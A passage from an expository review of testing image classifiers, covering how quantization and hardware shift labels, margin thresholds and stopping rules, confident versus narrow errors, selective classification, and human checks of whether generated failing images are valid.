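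The processor matters too. In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran one 8-bit version of ResNet-50 on several processors. Two processors agreed on all 1,000 images when they used the same low-level routine for integer arithmetic, but on only 958 to 965 when the routines differed. With 32-bit numbers, every pair Shin compared agreed on all 1,000.

Retraining a network on the same data can change even more labels, because the new network starts from different random weights. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found substantial disagreement between retrained image classifiers, including on images that they classified correctly. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) measured an average disagreement of 9.5 per cent between pairs of models that differed only in their random starting point. Those models were not image classifiers, so the figure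 is only a rough guide.

| What changed | Share of labels that changed |
|---|---|
| Conversion software, 32-bit numbers (Rane) | 0% |
| Conversion to 16-bit numbers (Rane) | up to 0.33% |
| Compression to 8 bits, accuracy kept (Rane) | 2.42–4.07% |
| Images used to tune the same 8-bit compression (Rane) | 1.60–4.16% |
| Processor, same 8-bit network, different routines (Shin) | 3.5–4.2% |
| Random starting point for training (*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*) | 9.5% |

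Whether to allow for retraining depends on the purpose of the test. A tester approving one finished network for release can ignore it, but one studying whether a training method leads to a particular error needs failures that persist after retraining, and can check for this by training the network again.

### From label changes to a number

A minimum margin is useful because unstable labels tend to have small margins. Rane found that 3.65 per cent of images changed label for one compressed vision transformer, and 84 per cent of those were among the tenth of images with the smallest top-two margins. That works out to about 31 per cent of the images in that tenth, compared with about 0.6 per cent of the rest. A test generator that stops near the boundary produces images with similarly small margins, so its failures may be much less stable than the overall rate suggests.

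*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) proves a simple rule for the size of the floor. If no class's probability changes by more than *r*, the label can change only if

$$p_{(1)} - p_{(2)} \leq 2r$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities before the change. In the worst case, the leader loses *r* and the runner-up gains *r*. If compression never moves a probability by more than 0.04, a top-two margin above 0.08 guarantees the same label. By the same reasoning, a true-class margin above 0.08 guarantees that the answer stays wrong, although one wrong class may replace another.

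A floor based on the largest change can be far too high, because a single unusual input can determine it. *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026) compared a speech classifier's scores on two kinds of processor. For 95 per cent of the inputs, no score differed by more than about three millionths, but the largest difference was 1.19.

Another approach is to estimate the typical variation. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) treats compression as adding random noise to the margin, with a standard deviation of σ. If the original margin is *m*, the probability that the label changes is

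$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 16 per cent for a margin of σ, 2.3 per cent for 2σ and 0.13 per cent for 3σ. In 30 tests on models that score the answers of language models, between 88.9 and 100 per cent of the changes happened at margins below 2σ. The formula was less reliable for another type of model that judges answers. In one case it predicted that 23.6 per cent of decisions would change, but 37.6 per cent did.

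The noise depends on the number format, so a floor for one version of a network may not suit another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) examined the points where language models' outputs began to differ between processors. The median gap between the top two logits at those points was 0.125 with a common 16-bit format. With a method for reducing the noise, the median gap fell below 0.0001.

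No reasonable margin threshold helps if compression badly damages the network. In Rane's tests, one 8-bit version of EfficientNet changed 98 per cent of its labels, including many with large margins. Before running the main tests, Rane had predicted that small margins would identify the unstable labels for every compression method, but reports that this prediction failed.

A tester who has access to the other hardware can skip the estimate and rerun the failures there. The speech study did this with 5,157 altered recordings that had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. On the second processor, 5,152 were still wrong, including one that was assigned a different wrong class. Rerunning shows whether each failure is stable, but only on the hardware tested.

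### Objective, stopping rule or filter

A tool can use a margin in three ways. It can use the margin as an objective, so that the search keeps changing the image to make the margin larger. It can use the threshold δ as a stopping rule, so that the search can end once the margin reaches δ. Or it can use δ as a filter, removing failures with smaller margins only after the search has ended. The same value of δ can give very different failure counts depending on how the tool uses it.

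Labib and colleagues used a stopping rule, and their ImageNet results show how much it matters:

| Minimum confidence | Images that reached the target | Mean confidence | Change to the image | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 0.35 | 1.44% | 23 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 0.66 | 1.55% | 24 |
| 0.70 | 99% | 0.81 | 1.73% | 26 |
| 0.90 | 98% | 0.94 | 2.03% | 29 |

When the search had no minimum confidence, the mean confidence was 0.35. At most 39 per cent of the images can therefore have had a confidence of 0.9 or more, so a filter at 0.9 would have removed at least 61 per cent of them. When the search had a target of 0.9, 98 per cent of the images reached it, with a mean confidence of 0.94. The network could make confident errors on nearly all of these images, but the first search stopped before finding those errors.

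Reaching the extra confidence took six more steps on average and changed the image about 40 per cent more. An automatic measure of similarity to the original stayed at 0.99, but Labib and colleagues did not ask people whether the images still showed the same thing.

The ImageNet comparison by Weissl and colleagues required no minimum margin, so HyNeA, Mimicry and GIFTbench could all stop as soon as the label changed. A search that stops this early tends to return narrow failures, though a large final step can carry an image well past the boundary. Filtering the results at δ = 0.5 would count only the confident failures the tools happened to find, and would understate how many they could have found. A fair comparison would require running the tools again and stopping them only when they reach that margin.

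A threshold can also apply to the seed. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* accepts a seed only if the network labels it correctly, gives its class at least a minimum probability, and has a top-two margin of at least δ. The paper gives neither values nor reasons for the two thresholds. Its failure criterion has no margin, so any label other than the seed's class counts as a failure, even if the network is not confident in it.

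The seed filter is useful because a changed label may reveal little about the edit if the network was already unsure about the seed. But a stricter filter removes the seeds closest to the boundary, which are the easiest to turn into failures. The same paper describes a way to rescue rejected seeds by moving their latent codes towards the average code until the seeds pass the filter. On handwritten digits, 12 of the 15 failures that people confirmed as valid came from these seeds.

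One of the paper's two search methods also makes narrow failures likely. It blends the seed with an image from another class and uses binary search to find the smallest amount of blending that changes the label. The resulting image is close to the boundary even when the seed is clear.

### Reporting the whole curve

An invented example shows how a single threshold can mislead. Two tools test the same network with the same number of attempts. Tool X finds ten failures, with margins of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90. Tool Y finds five, with margins of 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90.

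| δ | Tool X | Tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.10 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |

X finds twice as many failures as Y at δ = 0 but fewer at δ = 0.2, where it finds 3 and Y finds 5. Both results are correct, and a paper that reported only one would mislead readers about how the tools compare. If differences between processors can remove errors with margins below 0.05, three of X's failures may not be reproducible, but X still has 7 failures without them, compared with 5 for Y.

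The remedy is to report the number of failures at every threshold:

$$N(\delta) = \text{number of wrong answers with a margin of at least } \delta$$

Drawing this curve requires no extra tests, because the tester only has to save the margin of each failure. Readers can then apply the threshold that suits their own use. If the tester also needs a headline figure, they should choose δ before seeing the results and explain the choice. The tester should label the curve with the type of margin and its scale, and mark any measured noise floor.

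A curve from one run still depends on that run's stopping rule. If X stopped at the first changed label while Y kept increasing the margin, the table reflects their stopping rules as much as their ability to find failures. The tester can separate the two by rerunning both tools with the stopping rule set to several values of δ, as Labib and colleagues did for one attack. This requires more runs, so the tester may have to settle for two or three values.

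Changing the threshold can also reverse the ranking of models in real data. In another part of their study, Sorokin and Friedl asked models to identify twelve features of each car scene, such as whether the driver wore a seat belt. Under the strictest criterion, where any wrong feature counted as a failure, ISU-Test made GPT-5-Chat fail in 88.2 per cent of scenes and a BMW prototype in 66.5 per cent. The researchers also scored each answer out of 1, giving more weight to safety-related features, and reported results at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 0.8, GPT-5-Chat failed in 10.5 per cent of scenes and the prototype in 20.8 per cent.

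Random scenes produced the same reversal, from 71.7 against 37.2 per cent to 1.8 against 5.7 per cent. The weights probably explain this, since GPT-5-Chat's most common error, the driver's emotion, had a weight of 0.05, while the prototype's, the direction of a baby seat, had a weight of 0.10.

### Repeated trials

Some models return only an answer, without probabilities, so a tester can't calculate a margin. If such a model's answers vary from run to run, the tester can repeat the same input and count how often the model is wrong.

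*VisualJevBench* (Zeng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to confirm attacks on models that answer questions about images. It keeps an altered image only if the model answers wrongly at least twice in up to three attempts. The main target, Jev, returns probabilities, but the procedure doesn't need them. On unaltered images, Jev's answers changed less than 2 per cent of the time for most types of question, and less than 5 per cent when it had to draw a box around an object.

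If each attempt is wrong with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least two wrong answers in three attempts is

$$3q^2 - 2q^3$$

For *q* = 0.02, this is about 0.1 per cent, so the rule removes nearly all occasional errors. For *q* = 0.5 it is 50 per cent, so half of the images on which the model is effectively guessing still pass. A search for failures will find many such images, because it tries many candidates and keeps those the model gets wrong. Requiring nine wrong answers in ten attempts would cut the pass rate for pure guessing to about 1 per cent, but would take more than three times as much computation.

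Sorokin and Friedl repeated some inputs and found that the model's outputs were consistent more than 90 per cent of the time. They considered this stable enough to run each scene only once during the search. When they later compared rendered scenes with photographs of real ones, they ran each image three times and took the majority answer for each feature.

Repeating a test on the same image does not measure the margin. A model that always picks its highest-scoring class gives the same answer every time, whether that class leads by 0.9 or by 0.001, so ten wrong answers out of ten show only that the error is repeatable on that computer. To find out whether the error is narrow, the tester has to change something, for example by running the model on different hardware or making the image slightly brighter.

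## Is a confident error more serious than a narrow one?

If a system sends low-confidence inputs to a person for review, a confident error is more dangerous than a narrow one because nobody checks it. If the system acts on every label, both errors have the same effect. Researchers have built test tools for both situations, some that search for confident errors and others that search for inputs to which the network gives two nearly equal scores.

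### Systems that can abstain

Researchers use the term selective classification for systems that abstain when a network's confidence is below a cut-off. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, define it with a confidence score *s* and a cut-off τ:

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \hat{y}(x) & \text{if } s(x) \geq \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The usual score is the highest softmax probability. Suppose a network labels 1,000 photographs and gets 100 of them wrong:

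| Confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 110 | 35 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 250 | 17 |
| 0.95 and above | 500 | 8 |

The cut-off determines how many of these errors the system acts on:

| Cut-off | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Error rate among accepted | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 920 | 60 | 6.5% | 80 |
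| 0.8 | 775 | 25 | 3.2% | 225 |
| 0.95 | 508 | 8 | 1.6% | 492 |

At a cut-off of 0.8, a person sees 225 photographs and can correct 75 of the 100 errors. The other 25, all confident errors, go through unchecked. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 lets the person correct 17 more but more than doubles their workload.

Of the four cat outputs, only C, with fox at 0.90, would pass a cut-off of 0.8. D would go to a human reviewer, although its true-class margin is 0.41.

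*A3Rank* measures how many errors can pass a cut-off in practice. The researchers ran a small network, ResNet20, on images from three collections after adding simulated snow, frost, fog and changes of brightness.

| Collection | Wrong overall | Wrong among images above 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.7% | 9.6% | 8.0% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.1% | 17.9% | 13.5% | 8.9% |
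| CINIC-10 | 18.0% | 9.3% | 6.9% | 4.2% |

Even with a cut-off of 0.9, about one in 17 of the CIFAR-10 images that the system accepted had a wrong label.

### Searching for confident errors

Since even a calibrated network makes some confident errors, *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, from 2020, judges a search by the ratio

$$\frac{\text{errors found}}{\sum_{x} \big(1 - \text{confidence in } x\big)}$$

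where the sum covers every image that a person labels during the search. Among 20 photographs labelled with a confidence of 0.9, two errors would be expected, so finding eight would give a ratio of 4. A ratio near 1 means that the search has done no better than picking images of similar confidence at random.

The study's own search measures how much an image's pixels must change before the predicted label changes. It compares this with the usual amount for images classified with the same confidence, and a person then labels the images that need unusually little change. In one test, the researchers trained a network to separate cats from dogs on images with all the black cats removed. The search found errors at four times the expected rate after 20 labels and at more than twice the expected rate after 50, while the rival methods stayed close to the expected rate.

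Many of the misclassified images showed dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which pointed to a specific weakness in the training data. These images were also closer to the decision boundary, measured in pixels, than other images with the same confidence. A small edit can therefore reverse an error even when the classifier is confident.

A search of existing photographs can only find errors that are in the collection. Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Bayes-TrEx*, generate new images for which the network has a requested confidence *c*. They sample images in proportion to

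$$p(x)\; p(\text{confidence} = c \mid x)$$

The first factor favours images that are likely in the chosen domain, and the second favours those with the requested confidence *c*. Exact matches are too rare to find, so the method also accepts confidences close to *c*.

One way to find confident errors is to train an image generator on every class except one, then look for images that the network confidently assigns to the missing class. If the generator never produces that class, every such image is an error. Some thin 8s were classified as 1s, a mistake a person might also make, but a network trained on pictures of clothing labelled chunky shoes as bags. Another test used computer-drawn scenes whose contents were known exactly. One scene contained only cubes and cylinders, yet the network gave a 97.1 per cent probability that it contained one sphere. Deleting a small red cylinder reduced this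 to 0.1 per cent.

Booth and colleagues also compared two networks for reading handwritten digits. One was trained only on photographed house numbers, and the other was also adapted to unlabelled handwriting. The adapted network was more accurate overall, at 71 per cent against 61. But among generated images that each network labelled with high confidence, the adapted network was right only 72 per cent of the time, against 80 per cent for the other. A system that abstains at low confidence might therefore be safer with the network that is less accurate overall, although this comparison used only 100 images per network.

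### Ranking images that all look safe

Testers with many unlabelled images often label the ones with the lowest confidence first. This finds plenty of narrow errors but leaves confident ones until last. In the *A3Rank* experiments, one such method, DeepGini, ranked 50,000 altered CIFAR-10 images by how evenly the network had spread its probabilities. The top 5,000 included 84 errors with confidence above 0.7 and none above 0.8.

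A3Rank looks for signs of error in slightly changed copies of each image. It makes the kinds of change used in training, such as cropping and flipping, because a well-trained network should give all the copies the same label. It then adjusts the network's confidence in the original label according to how the copies' labels compare with it, and sends the images with the lowest adjusted confidence to a person first.

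One example in the paper is an image that the network labelled "bird" with a probability of 0.95 and "cat" with 0.02. Of four copies, the network labelled two "cat", one "bird" and one something else. The calculation takes "cat" as the majority label and goes as follows:

- The copy labelled "bird" adds its lead for bird over cat, 0.66 − 0.06 = 0.60.
- The copy with a third label subtracts the amount by which that label beat bird, 0.36 − 0.27 = 0.09.
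- Each copy labelled "cat" adds two negative numbers, its own difference between bird and cat and the original's difference between cat and bird. For the first copy this is (0.05 − 0.40) + (0.02 − 0.95) = −1.28, and for the second it is −1.37.

The total is 0.95 + 0.60 − 0.09 − 1.28 − 1.37 = −1.19, so the image moves towards the front of the queue despite its high confidence. The original's confidence increases the size of the two large negative terms, because a confident answer is especially suspicious when the copies contradict it.

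On average, A3Rank found 53 per cent more errors made with confidence above 0.7 than the best rival method, 104 per cent more above 0.8 and 302 per cent more above 0.9. The rival methods found very few errors at the high cut-offs. All these results come from one network design, and a person still has to label the top-ranked images.

### Errors that a second network repeats

Engineers often average the outputs of several networks to reduce errors. *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (Inoue, 2019) found that averaging helped with narrow errors but hardly at all with confident ones. The experiment used two copies of GoogLeNet, an older image classifier, that differed only in the random numbers used during training. Inoue sorted 50,000 ImageNet photographs by the first network's confidence and compared the two networks' labels.

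In the most confident tenth of images, the first network made 43 errors, and the second made the same mistake on every one. In the next tenth, the two disagreed on only 3 of 139 errors. Averaging the networks also left the error rate unchanged, at 29.6 per cent, between the 50th and 60th percentiles, counting down from the most confident. The improvement came from images with lower confidence.

Inoue attributes this to what the networks have learned. Near a boundary that both networks have learned, random differences in training can put an image on either side, and averaging cancels some of that variation. A confident error can arise when a network has failed to learn a boundary, perhaps because the training data contained too few examples of an unusual kind of cat. A second network trained on the same data is likely to miss it too.

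These networks are old, and a much better second network could correct some confident errors. But Inoue also added GoogLeNet to the less accurate AlexNet and saw no significant gain among the fifth of images on which AlexNet was most confident. Testers who compare two networks to avoid labelling images are therefore likely to miss many confident errors.

### A better signal than confidence

Shin and Kim try to catch confident errors while the system is running. Their method, Canary, uses the list of numbers that a network calculates just before its final layer. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the list has 768 numbers. Canary works in four steps:

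1. It collects these lists for training images that the network classified correctly, finds the 512 directions in which they vary most, and removes them. Shin and Kim argue that this variation mostly separates the classes, which the network's confidence already reflects.
2. For a new image, it measures how far the remaining part of the list is from those of training images in the predicted class, using the distance to the 100th nearest one.
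3. It converts both the confidence and this distance into ranks between 0 and 1, by comparison with correctly classified images kept out of training.
4. It combines the two ranks with a weight *w*.

If $s_m$ is the rank for confidence and $s_r$ the rank for how typical the image is of its predicted class, the combined score is

$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

Suppose one image has ranks of 0.60 for confidence and 0.02 for typicality, and another has 0.50 for both. With *w* = 0.70, the scores are −1.53 and −0.69, so the second image ranks as more trustworthy despite its lower confidence. With *w* = 0.95, the scores are −0.68 and −0.69, so the first image ranks slightly higher. Shin and Kim chose the weight for each network using ordinary photographs. It was 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence was a relatively poor guide to its errors, and up to 0.95 for networks whose confidence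 was a better guide.

They tested each of five networks on 75 settings of image corruption and two collections of unusual pictures. Their main measure is the average error rate over all possible confidence cut-offs, minus the lowest average that any ordering of the same answers could achieve. For example, if five answers in order of decreasing confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, the error rate as the system accepts one more image at a time is 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which averages 0.197. Putting both errors last would give 0.13, so the excess is 0.067.

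By this measure, Canary did at least as well as the network's own confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and condition. It also beat 19 other methods on average for every network, apart from a near-tie on ResNet-50. But the gains were small. The chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for ViT-B/16 and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4.

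Even with better tuning, Canary would also miss errors on images that resemble typical members of the wrong class, because both the confidence and the distance would look normal. The best evidence available in 2026 therefore still supports looking for confident errors before release, since safeguards will miss many of them in use.

### What an attacker wants

In *Wild Patterns*, a review of attacks on machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) begin a security test by specifying the attacker's goal, knowledge of the system and ability to change its input. If the goal is to get a wrong label past a system that abstains below a confidence cut-off, a narrow error is useless. An attacker who knows the cut-off would keep changing the image until the confidence exceeded it, and the ImageNet experiment by Labib and colleagues suggests that this can take only a few more steps. A tester who stops at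 the first wrong label would not find out whether such an attack works.

Biggio and Roli also illustrate why testers should try attacks of increasing strength. A classifier that is more accurate than another on ordinary inputs may get worse faster as the attacker makes larger changes. Comparing the two only on ordinary inputs, or only at the smallest change that causes an error, could favour the wrong one.

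But not every attacker needs a confident error. Biggio and Roli separate attacks that evade a system from attacks that stop it working for its legitimate users. Someone could attempt the second kind by lowering the network's confidence in thousands of images, so that the people who review them can't keep up. The labels might all still be correct. A tester who looked only for confident errors would miss this attack.

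### Testing at the boundary

Boundary testing is an old technique in ordinary software, where mistakes often appear at the edges of the permitted range. Weissl and colleagues give the example of a function that adds two whole numbers. A tester might try five values for each number (the smallest permitted, the next one up, an ordinary value, the second largest and the largest), which makes 25 combinations. Image classifiers have no list of edges, so a tool has to search for places where the label changes.

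Mimicry, which steers a seed towards its runner-up class, does this by minimising

$$\frac{|p_o - p_t|}{p_o + p_t}$$

where $p_o$ is the probability of the seed's class and $p_t$ that of the target. With cat as the seed's class and fox as the target, the four cat outputs score 0.01 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.89 for C and 0.80 for D. A has the smallest margin of the four and is the best result for Mimicry, while C has the largest and is the worst. An image with cat at 0.49 and fox at 0.48 would score as well as A, although it is not a failure.

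The formula ignores the other classes. An output of 0.10 for both cat and fox and 0.75 for dog would score a perfect 0. Weissl and colleagues evaluate the finished images with a stricter measure, which is the straight-line distance between the network's probabilities and an exact tie between the two classes. By this measure, A is 0.03 from a tie and this third output is 0.94 away.

By that measure, Mimicry's images were closer to a tie than those of two older tools, SINVAD and DeepJanus, on every image collection where the tools could run. On handwritten digits, the difference from SINVAD was small enough to be due to chance.

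The researchers also asked people which classes they could see in a sample of the images. For Mimicry's handwritten digits, people chose the original class 46 per cent of the time and the target class 42 per cent of the time. The near-tie in the network's scores therefore described these images fairly, and it would be harsh to treat a narrow preference for the "wrong" digit as a serious fault. On ImageNet, the figures were 19 and 6 per cent. People saw neither class most of the time, so the tie gave little information about a confusion that would matter.

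### Where the label changes

The position of the boundary can be more informative than the size of the margin. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, argue that a good classifier should start making mistakes only where the image has become hard for people too. Their tool, DeepJanus, looks for pairs of similar images in which the network classifies one correctly and the other incorrectly.

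DeepJanus represents a handwritten digit as a set of curves and changes its shape by moving their control points. It searches for pairs of images that lie on either side of the boundary between correct and incorrect classification. For each image in a pair, it subtracts the highest probability among the other classes from the true class's probability, then multiplies the two results. The product is negative when the network classifies one image correctly and the other incorrectly. The search also favours pairs whose members are close together and pairs that differ from those already found.

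Riccio and Tonella compared two digit classifiers, one 99.11 per cent accurate and the other 84.34 per cent. People looked at 90 misclassified images from each classifier's boundary and rated their confidence from −2 to 2.

| Classifier | Images that people recognised as the original digit | Mean confidence for those images |
|---|---|---|
| 99.11% accurate | 69 of 90 | 0.46 |
| 84.34% accurate | 82 of 90 | 1.52 |

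People found images from the good classifier's boundary hard to read even when they read them correctly, whereas the poor classifier failed on digits that people found easy. In a second study, pairs of people compared one image from each classifier's boundary. Both said the poor classifier's image was easier to read in 77 of 100 comparisons, both chose the good classifier's in 4, and they disagreed in the other 19.

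A similar test of a simulated self-driving car gave an even clearer result. The researchers looked for roads on which the car barely left its lane, and checked whether the bends met American road design guidelines. Only 1 of the 142 roads found for the better system met them, compared with 56 of 229 for the worse system, so the better system's failures were mostly on roads that should not be built.

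The strongest reason not to dismiss narrow errors seems to be that two errors can differ in seriousness even if their margins are the same. An error just across the boundary is a serious sign of weakness if the image is an obvious 5, but a minor one if people can't agree on what the image shows.

Boundary inputs may be uncommon in use, though. Among 10,000 ordinary handwritten digits, Booth and colleagues found only 12 for which the network gave two classes between 40 and 60 per cent each. They also struggled to generate sharp, realistic examples. To check whether their method was at fault, they trained a network to give ambiguous predictions, and then found examples easily with the same method. Near-ties are probably more common on ImageNet, which has many similar classes.

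Narrow and confident errors can also have different causes, so a tester who looks for only one kind will miss weaknesses that cause the other. In *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) rank test images by two signals. The first, which helps find errors near a boundary, is whether an image is about as close to another class's training images as to those of the predicted class. The second, which helps find confident errors on unusual images, is whether the image is far from the predicted class's training images. The ranking that combines both signals came first or second among 24 methods in all 18 of their comparisons.

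### What confidence leaves out

High confidence doesn't show that an image is valid. In *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) trained an image generator to maximize a classifier's confidence in a requested class, using datasets of handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Their examples look nothing like the training images, yet the classifiers gave them probabilities close to 1. The classifiers were simple, and the paper doesn't measure how often the method works, but a few examples are enough to refute the idea that a classifier is confident only when an image resembles its training data.

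Booth and colleagues saw the same problem with recognisable images. They trained a classifier only on the digits 0, 1, 3, 6 and 9, and generated images of the other five digits. The classifier labelled some of these with about 99 per cent confidence, although none of its labels was correct. A tester who sorts failures by margin could therefore rank invalid images first.

A wrong reference label can also make a correct prediction look like a confident error. Among 10,000 handwritten digits from a standard test set, Booth and colleagues found 84 that the network had apparently misclassified with a confidence of at least 85 per cent. When they checked the images by hand, 60 of the 84 had the wrong label in the test set, so only 24 were real errors. Wrong labels may also explain some of the 43 errors that Inoue's two networks shared. The same problem arises when an edit to a seed image makes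 its label wrong. Testers should therefore check the most confident failures by hand before reporting them.

Even when the image is valid and the label is right, the margin doesn't measure how harmful a mistake is. Suppose a mushroom identification app labels a poisonous mushroom as edible with 0.55 confidence, and confuses two edible species with 0.99 confidence. If the app shows every answer to its users, the narrow error is worse.

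Narrowly mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one can still be worse than confidently confusing two edible ones, even if the app sends doubtful cases to an expert. If eating the poisonous mushroom is 1,000 times as harmful as confusing the edible ones, and the expert misses one mistake in 50, the expected harm of the narrow error is 1,000 / 50 = 20, compared with 1 for the confident error, which nobody checks. The confident error would be more serious only if the expert missed fewer than one mistake in 1,000.

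## Why can a pile of wrong labels fail to show that testing was adequate?

A label counted as wrong may not be the network's mistake, because the test generator's edit may have changed or destroyed what the image shows. Even real mistakes may not show that the testing was thorough, since hundreds of them can come from one weakness in one small part of the input space. Researchers have studied the first problem by asking people what they see in the images, and the second by grouping failures by cause and measuring what the tests left out.

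### What people see in the failing images

In a 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella used five test generators to make misclassified images. Each tool made 100 from handwritten 5s and 100 from house-number 5s. All except DeepJanus, which can't handle complex photographs, also made 20 from photographs of pizza. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, while SINVAD and Feature Perturbations use generative models.

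Two of the 220 crowd workers judged each image. For digits, they picked one of the ten classes or said the image was not a digit. Riccio and Tonella left out images that only one worker considered valid. The table gives the percentage of the remaining images that were valid and the percentage of valid images that still belonged to the seed's class.

| Tool | Handwritten: valid | Label preserved | House numbers: valid | Label preserved | Pizza: valid | Label preserved |
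|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| SINVAD | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

A simple count of wrong labels is most misleading for SINVAD on house numbers. The workers agreed about the validity of 74 of its 100 images and accepted 67 as house numbers, but only 9 per cent of those 67 still showed a 5. So at most about six of the 100 wrong labels were clear mistakes about a recognisable 5. Most of the other images were good pictures of a different digit.

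Some of the remaining images could still be real errors. If an edit turns a 5 into a 1 and the network classifies the result as a 6, the network is wrong by either label. The share of preserved labels is therefore a minimum for the share of real errors among valid images. The house-number results are also hard to interpret because the originals are small and often blurred. Apart from an attention check, the surveys contained only generated images, so they didn't measure how often people misread the unedited ones.

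*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GIFTbench, shows how a tool's settings affect the results. The study applied the same search, which stops at the first wrong label, to three kinds of image generator. It ran the search once with a small initial step, meaning small changes to the latent codes, and once with a step ten times larger. Then 364 people assessed the results, some of which are in the table.

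| Images and generator | Initial step | Wrong labels | Valid | Valid and label preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, autoencoder | small | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| | large | 99 | 73 | 36 |
| House numbers, diffusion model | small | 66 | 26 | 15 |
| | large | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10, diffusion model | small | 78 | 47 | 29 |
| | large | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Pizza, diffusion model | small | 71 | 70 | 65 |
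| | large | 73 | 73 | 63 |

For house numbers, the larger step raised the number of wrong labels from 66 to 95 but cut the number of usable failures from 15 to 4. A researcher who chose the step size by counting wrong labels would have chosen the worse one. For pizza, almost nine in ten wrong labels passed both checks, so the count of wrong labels was a fair guide to the number of usable failures.

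The validity percentages in the two studies aren't comparable. Maryam and colleagues divided by the total number of wrong labels, so an image the two assessors disagreed on lowered the validity rate. Riccio and Tonella removed such images before calculating theirs.

### Twenty responses about HyNeA

HyNeA and GIFTbench tied in the ImageNet comparison of changed labels, but people judged their images very differently. Weissl and colleagues showed people the class name and asked whether the image contained an example of it (yes, no or unsure). They also asked people to rate the image's realism and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

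| Tool | Label preserved | Realism | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyNeA | 0.79 | 0.75 | 2.5% |
| GIFTbench | 0.46 | 0.44 | 7.5% |
| Mimicry | 0.29 | 0.39 | 7.5% |

If these rates hold for the whole comparison, about 79 of every 100 changed labels from HyNeA were real errors, against 46 for GIFTbench. The evidence for the exact figures is thin. The researchers split the images into two batches and received 11 usable responses for one and 9 for the other. Agreement between respondents, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Weissl and colleagues call this fair.

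The number of images is a bigger weakness than the number of respondents. Each of the two batches had ten images from HyNeA, ten from Mimicry and two from GIFTbench, so GIFTbench's score is based on four images. The difference between HyNeA and GIFTbench was statistically significant (p = 0.009), but adding respondents could not show whether those four images were typical. The difference between HyNeA and Mimicry is better supported, with 20 images from each.

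### Can software do the checking?

Human checks are expensive, so some testers use software to reject invalid images. Riccio and Tonella tested two such validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on house numbers should reconstruct a house number well and a picture of something else badly, so the validator rejects images with a large reconstruction error.

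The cut-off for this error raises the same kind of problem as a margin threshold. DAIV picks the value that best separates the training images from unrelated images, such as pictures of clothing when the task is to read digits. SelfOracle fits a curve to the errors on ordinary training images, and the tester chooses what share of those images it may wrongly reject. Riccio and Tonella set this share at 0.01 per cent.

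The validators matched human judgement 78 per cent of the time on average, but they made systematic mistakes. People agreed that 75 of DeepXplore's handwritten digits were valid, but DAIV rejected 65 of these and SelfOracle rejected 60, mainly because DeepXplore often lightened the black background. Both validators accepted all of SINVAD's pizza images, although people agreed about 10 of them and rejected 4 of those. The autoencoder had learned the colours and textures of ordinary photographs and could reconstruct an incoherent mixture of them. Neither validator checks whether an image still shows its original digit, so even a perfect one would miss the main problem with SINVAD's house numbers.

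### When the reference label is wrong

A reported failure can be false even on an unedited image, because the reference label may be wrong. This was true of most of the apparent confident errors that Booth and colleagues checked by hand. Generated images inherit such labeling mistakes from their seeds, although testers avoid some of them by using only seeds for which the network's prediction matches the reference label.

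ImageNet gives each photograph a single class, even if it shows several objects. If a photograph labeled "pizza" shows a teddy bear next to a pizza and the network answers "teddy bear", the tester records a failure, although most people would accept the answer. To detect this wrongly recorded failure, the tester would have to ask people whether "teddy bear" is acceptable, as well as whether the image contains a pizza.

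### What a margin can and can't filter out

A margin threshold removes wrong labels that depend on a tiny difference in scores, including those that rounding could reverse. It may also remove some images that people find ambiguous, such as Mimicry's handwritten digits, on which people were almost equally divided between two classes.

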